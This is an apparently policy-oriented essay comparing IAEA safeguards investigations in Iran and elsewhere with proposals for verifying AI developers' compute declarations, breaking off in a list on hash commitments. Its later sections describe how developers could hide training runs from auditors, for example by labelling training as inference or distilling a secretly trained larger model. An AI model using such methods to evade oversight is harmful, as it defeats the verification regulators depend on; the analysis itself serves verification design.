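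These amounts are a thousandth of the IAEA's significant quantity for natural uranium, which is 10 tonnes. But neutron sources need very little uranium, so even a small amount of undeclared metal was a reason for concern.

Some of the natural uranium particles at Turquzabad had the same distinctive proportions of uranium-236 and uranium-234 as the laboratory's material. This match is stronger evidence than the one between Varamin and Turquzabad, because a saboteur would have needed uranium from the same foreign source. Iran said it had received no information about the match with the laboratory's material. The agency acknowledged that it had told Iran only recently and that Iran might need more time to reply.

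### The finding of 12 June 2025

Grossi concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Albright and colleagues identify this programme as the Amad Plan, which they describe as a crash program to build nuclear weapons, and criticize the IAEA for not naming it. The IAEA could not determine whether the material from the undeclared sites had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards.

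On 12 June 2025 the Board adopted a resolution with the same title as the report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate fully since 2019 was non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found, under Article 19, that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted to weapons. The Board postponed its report to the Security Council, and the sponsors called this a "final opportunity" for Iran to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025).

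Iran's main legal objection was that the Board had closed these matters in December 2015, after the agency's assessment of past weapons work. Grossi answered in October 2026 that the new resolutions dealt with possible undeclared nuclear material the agency had identified later. The distinction is reasonable because the 2015 vote had left the question of undeclared material open, but it is harder to maintain for Lavisan-Shian, which inspectors had first examined in 2004.

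### The attacks and Iran's accusation

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the resolution. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June.

Iranian officials said the agency's findings had served as a pretext for the attack. Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, accused Grossi of facilitating both the resolution and the bombing. In a letter to the Security Council published by the United Nations (2025), Iran complained that he had not condemned threats against its nuclear sites but had protested at once when it barred some of his inspectors.

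Israel could not have prepared such a campaign in a day, though the timing makes the accusation understandable. The resolution itself called for diplomacy, and Grossi told the Board that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. Even if the attackers did use the findings as a pretext, inspectors still found the uranium particles and could not account for the missing metal.

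Iran's argument is stronger as a reason for withholding information now. A declaration of where a country keeps its enriched uranium is also a list of targets, and inspectors cannot guarantee that it will stay secret. The IAEA has also had trouble keeping its own information from Iran. In May 2025 it reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analyzed highly confidential agency documents. Albright and colleagues say that these included questions inspectors planned to ask.

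### Losing track of declared uranium

The investigation of the four sites concerned uranium that Iran had never declared. After the attacks, the IAEA also lost track of uranium it had already measured.

Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day. Their visits, seals and cameras gave the agency what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where declared material is. The agency could therefore add each month's production to a verified total. *Iran Increased Stockpile of Near Weapons-grade Uranium Before Israeli Attack* (Liechtenstein, 2025) puts the last total, as of 13 June, at an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. At 60 percent, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

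Iran also had 8,599.6 kilograms of low-enriched uranium that the agency can no longer locate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Concerned about an Enrichment Facility of Unknown Location in Isfahan* (2026), an Arabic newspaper report citing Bloomberg.

Weapons usually contain uranium enriched to about 90 percent, so Iran would probably want to enrich the 60 percent material further. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) concluded that the June attacks had destroyed or disabled almost 22,000 centrifuges, all that Iran had installed at its three enrichment sites. But Iran may have a fourth site. On 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's resolution, it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report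 says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that the attackers also bombed.

*Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes the agency's several attempts to restart inspections. In September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for returning to all the declared facilities. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution. In January 2026 the agency warned that without declarations and access it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. Iran replied that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under the threat of attack, according to Newsday (2026). By then Iran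 had let inspectors into nearly all the undamaged facilities at least once.

In February satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrances to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. The vehicles could have been there to remove material, make repairs, or block the entrances against another attack. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency suspended its inspections a second time.

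A political solution seemed close in June, when Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on disposing of the enriched uranium. One option was to dilute it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July. On 9 September the Board sent the case to the Security Council, its first referral of Iran in 20 years.

### The report of 13 November 2026

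In his report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material in Iran, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant that autumn but no other important facility. Grossi acknowledged the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation" and asked Iran to consider small technical steps toward letting inspectors return. Iran had written on 3 November that American threats still made normal safeguards impossible. The Board was due to discuss the report the following week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

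Grossi's double negative is deliberate. The agency has not reported that Iran moved the uranium to a weapons program, and his sentence would be equally true if every cylinder were still where inspectors last saw it. In June Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stockpile had stayed near Isfahan, but an impression cannot confirm that it did. The longer the gap in verification lasts, the more time Iran has to move or enrich material unseen.

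Iran's refusal to provide access is weak evidence either way. A government that had diverted uranium would keep inspectors out, but so might one that feared revealing targets to its enemies. The older findings, the shortage at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory and the particles at Turquzabad, are physical evidence against Iran's declarations. Iran had refused to explain them credibly for years before the bombing began.

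The agency asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for updated information on the damaged plants, so that it could again account for the declared stock. Inspectors would then have to find the cylinders, weigh them, measure the enrichment and compare the result with the total for 13 June 2025. Finding everything would largely settle whether any of that material had been diverted. A shortage would be harder to interpret, because the bombs may have buried some cylinders or broken them open.

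## What exposed the false declarations

Four kinds of evidence counted against these declarations: physical traces, such as dust or the apparent age of plutonium, that conflicted with a state's account of what it had done; quantities of material that didn't balance; documents or witnesses that contradicted the official story; and places the state had left out. The table sorts the main disputes by kind of evidence. It includes South Africa in 1991 and Iraq in 2002, whose declarations were doubted but largely held up. Times run from each declaration to the first serious evidence or allegation against it.

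| Kind | Claim | Evidence against it | Who supplied it | Time | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | North Korea 1992: one reprocessing campaign | Ages and isotopes of plutonium | Inspectors | 2 months | Grams or kilograms of extra plutonium |
| Trace | Iran 2003: no uranium gas used in centrifuges | Enriched particles at Kalaye Electric | Inspectors | About 7 months | Origin of the 36 percent particles |
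| Trace | Iran 2003: plutonium work over by 1993 | Plutonium that looked too young | Inspectors | Under a year | Whether Iran extracted more after 1993 |
| Balance | Iran 2003: two small gas cylinders were full | 1.9 kilograms missing | Inspectors | Weeks | Source of the gas traces in the storeroom |
| Balance | Iran 2003: all laboratory uranium declared | Too little of it in the dissolved waste | Inspectors | About 19 years | Where the metal went |
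| Balance | South Africa 1991: complete inventory | Uranium-235 totals that did not match | Inspectors | Under a year | Uranium used in experimental devices |
| Documents | Iraq July 1991: no weapon design | Reports found in Baghdad | Inspectors, directed by intelligence | Under 3 months | Whether Iraq kept design papers |
| Documents | Iraq 1992: only studies of a bomb | Papers released after a defection | Hussein Kamel, then Iraq | Over 3 years | Which foreigners had offered help |
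| Documents | Iran October 2003: complete centrifuge history | Signs of P-2 drawings | Former officials, inspections abroad | 3 months | What Iran did with the drawings until 2002 |
| Documents | Iraq 2002: no revived program | Niger letters, later exposed as forgeries | Governments | Under 2 weeks | How much explosive Iraq had really used up |
| Place | Iraq April 1991: no enrichment sites | Hidden magnets | Intelligence, then inspectors | 2 months | Whether duplicate sites existed, until after 2003 |
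| Place | North Korea 1992: no hidden waste stores | Satellite photographs | United States | About 5 months | What lay under the floor |
| Place | Iran 2003: full account of nuclear work | Archive, then particles at undeclared sites | Israel, then inspectors | About 15 years | Where the uranium is now |

### What inspectors found without help

Inspectors found the missing quantities themselves, using measurements and the state's own figures. They also found most of the traces, when they already knew which room to sample and the state let them in. But they had borrowed the technique, analysis of individual particles, from national intelligence services. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) say in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, that only those services used it before the IAEA began doing so in Iraq.

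Inspectors always depended on outsiders to find undeclared places. They usually needed outside help with documents too, although Iraqi scientists revealed some of their laser work in a seminar for inspectors.

Before 1991 the IAEA did not search public sources systematically. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that its staff and member states may have assumed that intelligence services would report any hidden program. In the year before the Gulf War, governments were tracking and blocking purchases for Iraq's secret centrifuge program, and at least one suspected the Tarmiya site, but none gave the agency evidence it could use. They may have had little to offer, since a blocked purchase does not show where the buyer's workshop is.

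Inspections and intelligence worked best together. At Yongbyon, plutonium samples raised doubts about North Korea's declaration, and satellite photographs showed inspectors where to look. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the Board's members were "stunned to silence" when the agency's staff showed them the photographs.

### Conditions that made detection possible

Swipe samples can detect work with uranium or plutonium because both leave traces that are hard to remove, but they cannot detect work that uses neither. They therefore could not have revealed Iran's tests of P-2 rotors, or Iraq's 1990 plan for a bomb made from safeguarded reactor fuel that it had not yet used.

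Inspectors also benefited from having several independent records of the same event, as they did for North Korea's reprocessing. Iraq's declared use of the explosive HMX in quarries left little besides paperwork, so inspectors could neither confirm nor refute the quantity. In South Africa, the uranium balance made a declaration look false, but independent records supported it.

Inspectors also need a declaration specific enough to disprove, such as North Korea's account of a single campaign. Iran has given no account of its enriched uranium since the attacks of June 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that Grossi told the Board verification had failed, but he had no new statement to disprove. A state that expects to be caught therefore has a reason to say as little as possible, as Iraq did in the 1990s, unless the agreement specifies what it must report.

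Finally, inspectors need the right to ask follow-up questions. Even the agency's rules from the 1960s required states to clarify their reports on request, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). In Iraq, inspectors kept asking questions for seven years, using much stronger powers, and each answer gave them new claims to check.

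The 1994 freeze in North Korea did not give inspectors this right. Carlson explains that while it lasted, inspectors could check nothing outside Yongbyon except one unfinished reactor. The agreement did not specifically address undeclared enrichment plants. When the United States accused North Korea of having an enrichment program, the inspectors had no authority to investigate, and the freeze collapsed over the accusation.

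### What the contradictions left unsettled

A contradiction rarely revealed how much material a state had hidden. Iran's missing gas was an exception. The particles at Turquzabad showed that uranium had been there, but not how much, because a few kilograms could leave the same particles as a few tonnes.

Cleaning a site removed only some of the evidence. Iran left particles behind at Kalaye Electric but removed the equipment that might have explained them. South Africa covered the test shaft at Vastrap, but Rosenthal and colleagues report that the agency pressed for an explanation of the site, and that this pressure helped persuade the government to disclose its weapons program in 1993.

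The known cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude lies that were never detected. Suppose states tell ten lies, five about handling nuclear material and five about work done only with computers and ordinary metal. If inspectors expose four of the first five and one of the others, traces will appear in 80 percent of the known cases, although only half the lies involved nuclear material. Anyone who counted only the known cases would overestimate how often traces expose a lie.

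The times in the table have the same bias. Most are shorter than a year, but the table leaves out every false declaration that nobody has contradicted yet. A table drawn up in 2020 would have left out Iran's laboratory uranium. Rosenthal and colleagues write that there have been "no significant diversions" of declared material under NPT safeguards agreements, but the evidence can show only that nobody has detected one.

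Luck also played a part. Iraq's program was discovered because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the resulting war. The Acronym Institute estimates that without the war, Iraq might have produced a weapon in late 1993. Two more entries in the table might still be missing if Hussein Kamel had not defected and Iran's archive had not been stolen.

### The reforms of the 1990s

The failure in Iraq led the IAEA to spend six years revising its methods. Its staff began with powers they already had, and in November 1991 proposed using information from governments, including intelligence, to decide when to request special inspections. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to such inspections, but expected them "only on rare occasions" and did not mention outside information, which some members opposed. A year later, the Board accepted the American photographs of Yongbyon.

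Another change in 1992 tightened the 180-day rule on design information. Under the old rule, which still applied to Iran when it built Natanz, Iraq could bring Al Atheer and two planned enrichment plants to an advanced stage of construction without a firm duty to report them. The new rule requires states to provide design information as soon as they decide to build.

In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, which was meant to produce a full set of proposals within two years. The agency divided the proposals into measures its existing agreements allowed, such as satellite imagery and environmental sampling, and measures that needed new legal authority. In 1995 its Board accepted sampling at any place inspectors were already entitled to visit.

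The other measures were harder to agree on. Governments worried about cost and commercial secrets, and Germany feared that the agency would look like an "international police force". Rosenthal and colleagues cite the researcher Oliver Meier, who found that Germany changed its position only after President Bill Clinton called Chancellor Helmut Kohl.

The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it must declare much more than nuclear material, including the whole fuel cycle from mines to waste, the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment, and government-controlled fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Under the protocol, Iraq would have had to declare its centrifuge workshops and its uranium extraction at Al Qaim. It could still have lied, but it would have had to make many more specific statements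 that inspectors could test.

The protocol also widened inspectors' access. They may go anywhere on the site of a declared facility, so under these rules Iraq could not have confined them to a few buildings at Tuwaitha. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, they must normally give 24 hours' notice to visit other locations they specify, but can give as little as two hours' notice for some inspections at declared facilities. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* says they may also take environmental samples beyond declared locations when the agency considers it necessary.

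Negotiators dropped several proposals to reach agreement. States have to report exports of specialized nuclear equipment, but the agency does not systematically verify the reports. The equipment lists omit dual-use goods and anything specific to building the weapon, so a state can leave a workshop that makes only detonators out of its declaration.

### What still depends on consent

The additional protocol binds only states that accept it. At the end of 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force, but 45 of them had no additional protocol, according to IAEA figures. The agency concluded for only 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. In 2026 the number was still 75, with another 63 states under evaluation, according to an EU statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The five nuclear-weapon states chose which measures to accept. The United States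 accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons.

A government can also stop applying the protocol. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. Iran applied it voluntarily until February 2006, later resumed, and stopped again in February 2021. The IAEA says that until Iran applies the protocol, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material.

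Inspectors needed to know where to look even while Iran was applying the protocol. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* cites a report that they made more than 100 visits under the protocol in about four years, up to 2018. Yet the agency began watching Turquzabad only after Netanyahu publicly named it. In 2020, while still applying the protocol, Iran kept inspectors out of Varamin and Marivan for months.

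Inspectors cannot force their way in. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state may also reject individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany the rest. If it refuses access, the agency can report this, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that enforcement is up to governments. States can refuse special inspections too. Rosenthal and colleagues count only one before 1993, in Romania, where the government had asked for it to clear up its predecessor's activities, and North Korea refused the next one.

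## Checking an AI-compute declaration against independent measurements

An AI agreement modeled on nuclear safeguards would require governments or companies to declare their compute, the computing work that AI chips do. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own. Developers use them mainly for training and inference. Training a model means running text or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question.

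The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Every chip has a maximum rate in FLOP per second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. The share of the maximum rate that a job achieves is its utilization. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to report how much compute each customer received:

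compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

The peak rate also needs a definition, because many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Someone who applies the 8-bit peak to a 16-bit job without adjusting the utilization will overestimate the compute by a factor of about two. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such ambiguities create loopholes in laws based on compute, and propose seven principles for accounting standards.

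### What companies must report now

Existing laws mostly concern individual models. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and requires the largest of them to publish a safety framework. Neither law requires a company to account for all its chips, so regulators cannot compare the reported training runs with the total work the chips could have done.

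The United States briefly required something closer to a nuclear declaration. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Senator Mark Warner has since proposed a package of bills that would introduce mandatory federal oversight of frontier models and their data centers, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. One bill would give the National Security Agency access to the models. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends giving the government more information about how companies automate AI research.

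As of December 2026, no international agreement appears to require countries to declare chips or compute. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) discusses a treaty restricting AI only as a possibility. David, who describes himself as a non-expert, thinks the technical tools for verifying such a treaty are not ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites.

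### What a checkable declaration would contain

The nuclear cases suggest asking for specific statements that inspectors can compare with somebody else's records. For compute, the declaration could include these items:

| Declared item | Records from other sources | What those records can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, by serial number and site | Manufacturers' sales records, customs data, satellite and infrared images | Resold or smuggled chips; images cannot count chips inside a building |
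| Power drawn | Utility meters, grid operators' data | Electricity generated on site |
| Jobs run, with dates | Power recordings and network records from inspectors' own equipment | Differences between jobs that look alike |
| Chip-hours per job (one chip working for one hour) | A cloud provider's billing records | Work on chips the declarer owns |
| Models produced | Public releases, customers' records | Models kept for internal use |

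Whether a record is independent depends on who makes the declaration. A company cannot easily alter its electricity supplier's meter or its government's customs files, but a government might be able to alter both. To check a government's declaration, inspectors would need records from abroad, such as a foreign chip maker's sales or the export data of the country that shipped the chips. Foreign suppliers' records were useful in Iraq for the same reason.

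*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud providers already collect usage data for billing and fraud detection, and that this data covers the main indicators regulators would need. But a customer can divide its work among several providers or countries, in which case no single provider has the total.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that auditors would have to verify both that the compute they can see follows the declared allocation and that the company has no compute hidden from them. These correspond to correctness and completeness in nuclear safeguards. The calculations below concern correctness and assume that auditors know about every chip.

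### A worked compute balance

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second. They run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40 percent utilization:

100,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.4 = about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If auditors have counted the chips but have not measured utilization, they might accept any figure from 30 to 50 percent. The chips could then have done anywhere between 2.3 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Those totals differ by about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so an undeclared training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, could go undetected.

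For example, the company might declare jobs totaling 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and secretly run another 10^26. Its declared total implies a utilization of 32 percent, while its true total of 3.5 × 10^26 implies 45 percent. Both are in the plausible range, and an honest company with badly tuned software could also run at 32 percent.

This calculation resembles a nuclear material balance. The equivalent of material unaccounted for would be

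compute unaccounted for = peak capacity × estimated utilization − declared compute

At an estimated utilization of 40 percent, the company's unaccounted compute is 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That figure could be off by 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP in either direction, so the true amount could be zero, and auditors would have no reason to accuse the company.

The uncertainty is much larger than in nuclear accounting. Even if the range from 30 to 50 percent spanned four standard deviations, one standard deviation would be 12.5 percent of the total, whereas the IAEA expects 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant. With a standard deviation of 1 percent, the missing 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP would be about 19 standard deviations from zero.

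### Narrowing the range

Better measurements of utilization would help most. Auditors could measure it on a random sample of chips throughout the 90 days. If they found that the true average was between 43 and 47 percent, the chips must have done at least 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the company would have to explain at least 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP that it had not declared.

Auditors could also estimate the compute for each training job from the model's size and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for standard models is six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would therefore take about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If a company declared this job and said it had kept all 100,000 chips busy for 90 days, the utilization would have been 31 percent. Auditors could then run the same code briefly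 on some of the chips. If utilization in that test was 45 percent, the job should have taken only about 62 days, and the company would have to explain what the chips did for the other four weeks.

A ledger of chip-hours makes such gaps easier to see. The 100,000 chips have 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the company has to record each one as a job, idle time or repairs. At 40 percent utilization, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, so the company would have to record nearly a third of the total as something else.

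If it recorded them as idle time, the ledger would not match the electricity meter. Suppose that each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts when working and 0.5 kilowatts when idle. The ledger would imply that the site had used about 240 gigawatt-hours of electricity, but the meter would show about 302, a difference too large for the weather to explain.

The meter would be much less useful if the company recorded the hidden training as inference for customers, because the chips would be busy in either case. Power draw differs between training and inference, but it also differs from one training job to another, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the software and the temperature of the chips.

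*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a conservative upper limit on how much covert computing could have taken place, based on a recording of power use and the possible ranges of a few physical quantities. It doesn't try to identify the kind of computing. This limit is the closest match to the limits of accuracy that the IAEA reports with its material balances. A low limit can clear a company, but a high one doesn't show that the company has hidden anything.

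Faster and more local measurements can also help identify the type of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current flowing into a GPU matches the work its operator declared. The recordings, made on an Nvidia H200 NVL data-center GPU, include training, inference and work unrelated to AI. In some of them, short episodes of training interrupt what is supposed to be inference for customers. The method depends on a reference recording of the declared work, and if that recording is corrupt, the check fails without warning. Nuclear laboratories have a similar problem if someone gives them a false standard, so inspectors would need to make or witness the reference recordings themselves.

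Other researchers propose recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would place the monitoring equipment on the link between the data center and the outside world, so inspectors would not have to trust every chip or server inside. The working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that rival governments would need records of individual jobs, not just totals such as training FLOP. Neither paper tries to solve the problem of undeclared hardware.

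These records also have to agree with one another. A company that disguised training as customer inference would need customers, payments, outgoing traffic and a pattern of electric current consistent with inference. It could probably fake some of these, but the payments would also have to appear in other companies' accounts.

### Dean and Larsen's proposal

The most detailed recent plan for this kind of declaration, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026), proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and let an independent auditor check. Dean and Larsen want companies to slow AI progress by moving compute from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, to safety research and serving customers. The disclosures would show whether a company had done so.

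Each company would first build a database of all its workloads. Every entry would give the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window, plus other details that depend on the kind of work:

- for research and development, the owner of the job, its code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents it started;
- for inference, the account that requested it, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the results feed into training;
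- for monitoring by AI systems, the same basic information and a link to the work being monitored.

The database would normally include transcripts of inference too, but not for customers whose contracts forbid the company from keeping their data. Auditors would need another way to classify that inference.

The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities, and the company would estimate how much compute was idle. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research and another 2 percent on customer inference that it later uses for training. It spends 19 percent on other customer inference, 4 percent on classifiers that look for misuse and 4 percent on non-capabilities research. The remaining 7 percent is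 idle.

The company might publish these figures every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and a list of discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects declared as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute declared as non-capabilities work went to capabilities research, 30 independent draws would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project. If the share were 2 percent, the chance would fall to 45 percent. Someone would still have to recognize the project from its description, and a company hiding capabilities research would presumably word that description carefully.

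Dean and Larsen concede that executives might lie, or that employees might deceive them. They also acknowledge that a company might improve its reported figures without technically lying, for example by relying on compute outside the company or by choosing generous labels for its research. They recommend that companies disclose the figures through a channel that carries legal liability, such as their financial reports, so that boards and chief executives have a reason to check the figures themselves.

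Larsen and Dean also argue that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think a stricter version with additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to get around the rules. Nobody has built such a system yet, so this estimate is much weaker evidence than the IAEA's figures for measurement error, which come from decades of work at real plants. Larsen and Dean (2026) reposted the plan the next day on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, where they wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail" and had published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

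An error of 6 percent would still be a great improvement on the simple balance. If it applies to total compute, a company with the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could hide about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, less than a fifth of the undeclared run. But that is nearly twice the EU's threshold, and the hidden compute would reach 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP if the error went in the same direction for a whole year. As with reprocessing plants, the same percentage error can hide more at a larger operation, so a company with a million such chips could hide 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

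An error of 6 percent may be small enough for Dean and Larsen's purpose. They roughly estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. If the error were 6 percentage points, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent. That would weaken the limit, but 21 percent is still far below the 66 percent in their example. An agreement that banned any training run above a certain size would need a much smaller error, because a single undetected run could violate it.

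### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The comparison works best for the chips themselves. A few manufacturers make nearly all of them, each chip can have a serial number, and inspectors can count them. A balance of chips bought, sold, scrapped and present should come out exactly, unlike a plutonium balance. Checking what the chips have done is harder.

Inspectors can count highly enriched uranium without judging its owner's intentions, because all of it is usable in a weapon. A count of chip-hours doesn't show whether they were put to a forbidden use, because the same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Even a single job can be ambiguous, since a company may use its answers to customers as training data, or learn something from safety research that makes its models more capable.

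Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary of capabilities research is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let harmful work escape the limit. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, so auditors would need to measure only total compute. Westover and Sheffield prefer a more complicated definition because the simplest one would stop companies from using their spare compute for safety research or customers.

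Units of compute are also less stable than units of nuclear material. A gram of plutonium-239 is the same everywhere, but auditors have to decide how many H100s a newer chip is equivalent to, and the answer may differ between training and inference. If one auditor counts 10,000 new chips as 20,000 H100s and another counts them as 30,000, their totals for the company will differ even if both counted the chips correctly. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a threshold in FLOP needs regular revision.

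The most serious difference between nuclear material and compute is that computing leaves no material to measure. Inspectors could still weigh Iran's uranium gas 12 years after its import, and they could check South Africa's past enrichment because uranium-235 is conserved. Computing has no such conservation law. Operators can't store unused chip-hours for inspectors to count later, and a chip that ran a forbidden job looks much like one that sat idle.

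A break in monitoring is therefore harder to repair for compute than for nuclear material. If inspectors regain access in Iran, they can look for the missing cylinders and compare what they find with the June 2025 total. If inspectors returned to a data center after 90 days away, they might find all 100,000 chips in their racks with the correct serial numbers, even though the chips had done 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP of unknown work. Only records made during those 90 days could show what that work was.

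A training run leaves one lasting product, the model, which is a file. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive. Copying the file leaves the original intact, so a stolen or hidden copy would never show up as a shortage. Inspectors who had the file could test whether it matched the training history its developer declared, much as nuclear inspectors tested the plutonium from Yongbyon.

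## Whether a trained model can contradict its declared history

The plutonium from Yongbyon contradicted North Korea's account because its mix of isotopes depended on how the fuel had been irradiated. Similarly, the training data, their order, the code and the random starting point together determine a trained model's parameters almost exactly. A laboratory can work back from plutonium-240 to burn-up, but nobody knows how to work back from a model's parameters to its training history. The developer therefore has to supply a history before inspectors can test whether it would have produced the model.

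### What the finished model shows

Without a training record, inspectors can learn little about how a developer made a model. They can count the parameters in the model's file, but they can't tell from it how many tokens the model was trained on. A trillion-parameter model's file is the same size whether the developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens or 40 trillion, although the second run takes more than twice as much compute.

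Inspectors could also test the model's abilities and compare its scores with those of models whose training compute they know, since models trained with more compute usually perform better. A model that did much better than others with the same declared compute would look suspicious.

This comparison is weak because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Suppose better methods every year halve the compute needed for a given score, and the inspectors' comparison models are two years old. An honest developer that used 10^25 FLOP would then seem to have used 4 × 10^25. Predicting abilities from compute is also unreliable, as Shavit points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring AI chips.

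Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's ability with much less compute. The stronger model may belong to another company that sells access to it, so a model that scores surprisingly well for its declared compute may still have been declared truthfully. But a developer could also secretly train a model with 10^26 FLOP, use its outputs to train a second model with 10^25 FLOP, and declare only the second model, stating its compute accurately.

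A finished model can provide more direct evidence against a statement about its data. If a developer declares that the data end in December 2025, and the model gives a detailed account of an event in March 2026, the statement is wrong. It may be an honest mistake, because nobody can check the date of every page in a dataset of trillions of words. If the model shows no knowledge of the event, that does not show the statement is true, because the developer can train the model not to discuss the subject.

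### Rerunning part of the declared training

Recomputation means rerunning a declared computation to check whether it gives the declared result. It is the closest equivalent to an isotopic test, but it works well only if the developer has committed to a history in advance.

Developers can do this with hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. Inspectors who hold the hash can therefore tell later whether the developer has changed the file, even if they have never seen it. The procedure has five steps:

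1. Before training, the developer fixes the code, the data and their order, and the random starting point, and gives inspectors the hashes.
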